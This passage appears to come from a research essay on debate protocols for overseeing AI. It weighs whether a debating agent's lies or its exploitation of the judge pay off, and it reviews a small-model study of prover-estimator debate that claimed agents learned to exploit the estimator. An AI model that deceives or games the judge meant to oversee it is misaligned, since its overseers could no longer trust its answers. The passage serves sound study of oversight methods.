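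That stability depends on real objections doing more damage than invented ones. With no lies left to find, the critic gets no reward for distinguishing real flaws from invented ones, so it might lose the ability to find real flaws while still objecting as aggressively as before. If its invented objections lower the exploit's win rate only from 90% to 75%, lying again does better than honesty. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposer kept improving despite such a critic, but nobody has reported a longer run with a nearly perfect proposer, which would show whether the mistakes eventually return.

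### An attempt to train the new protocol

*When Debate Fails*, by Hannah Guan and Charles Hou, seems to be the only study that has trained language models on prover-estimator debate. Guan and Hou write in the abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator. If they did, gradient training found a way to exploit the judge in a game designed to prevent that.

Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to debate questions about long reading passages. They updated the estimator at every iteration and the prover at every fifth, roughly as the theory recommends. In the main run, with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its distance from the starting model stayed almost flat. Since the prover barely changed, it can't have learned to exploit anybody. Guan and Hou remark that a frozen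 prover would probably have behaved in much the same way.

The larger models did little better. The estimator's errors still fluctuated heavily, and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator set nearly every probability close to 50%, even though it could read the passage. These models couldn't yet play the game well enough for its incentives to matter.

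The runs were also short. The prover was updated once every five iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gave it only 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to run 120 iterations. Rewards were noisy too, because they came from larger models' verdicts on subclaims that were often incoherent.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and that scale alone doesn't explain it, but their experiment can't separate structural causes from the effects of scale. They list as limitations that the set-up failed to learn even in non-adversarial settings and that it remains to be seen whether larger versions would provide a better test. The experiment is best read as a null result on small models. It shows that correct incentives don't guarantee learning, which is compatible with the theory, and it gives no evidence that lying wins under this protocol. For a better attempt, they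 propose starting with questions whose answers a program can verify, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, and only then letting the two players learn together.
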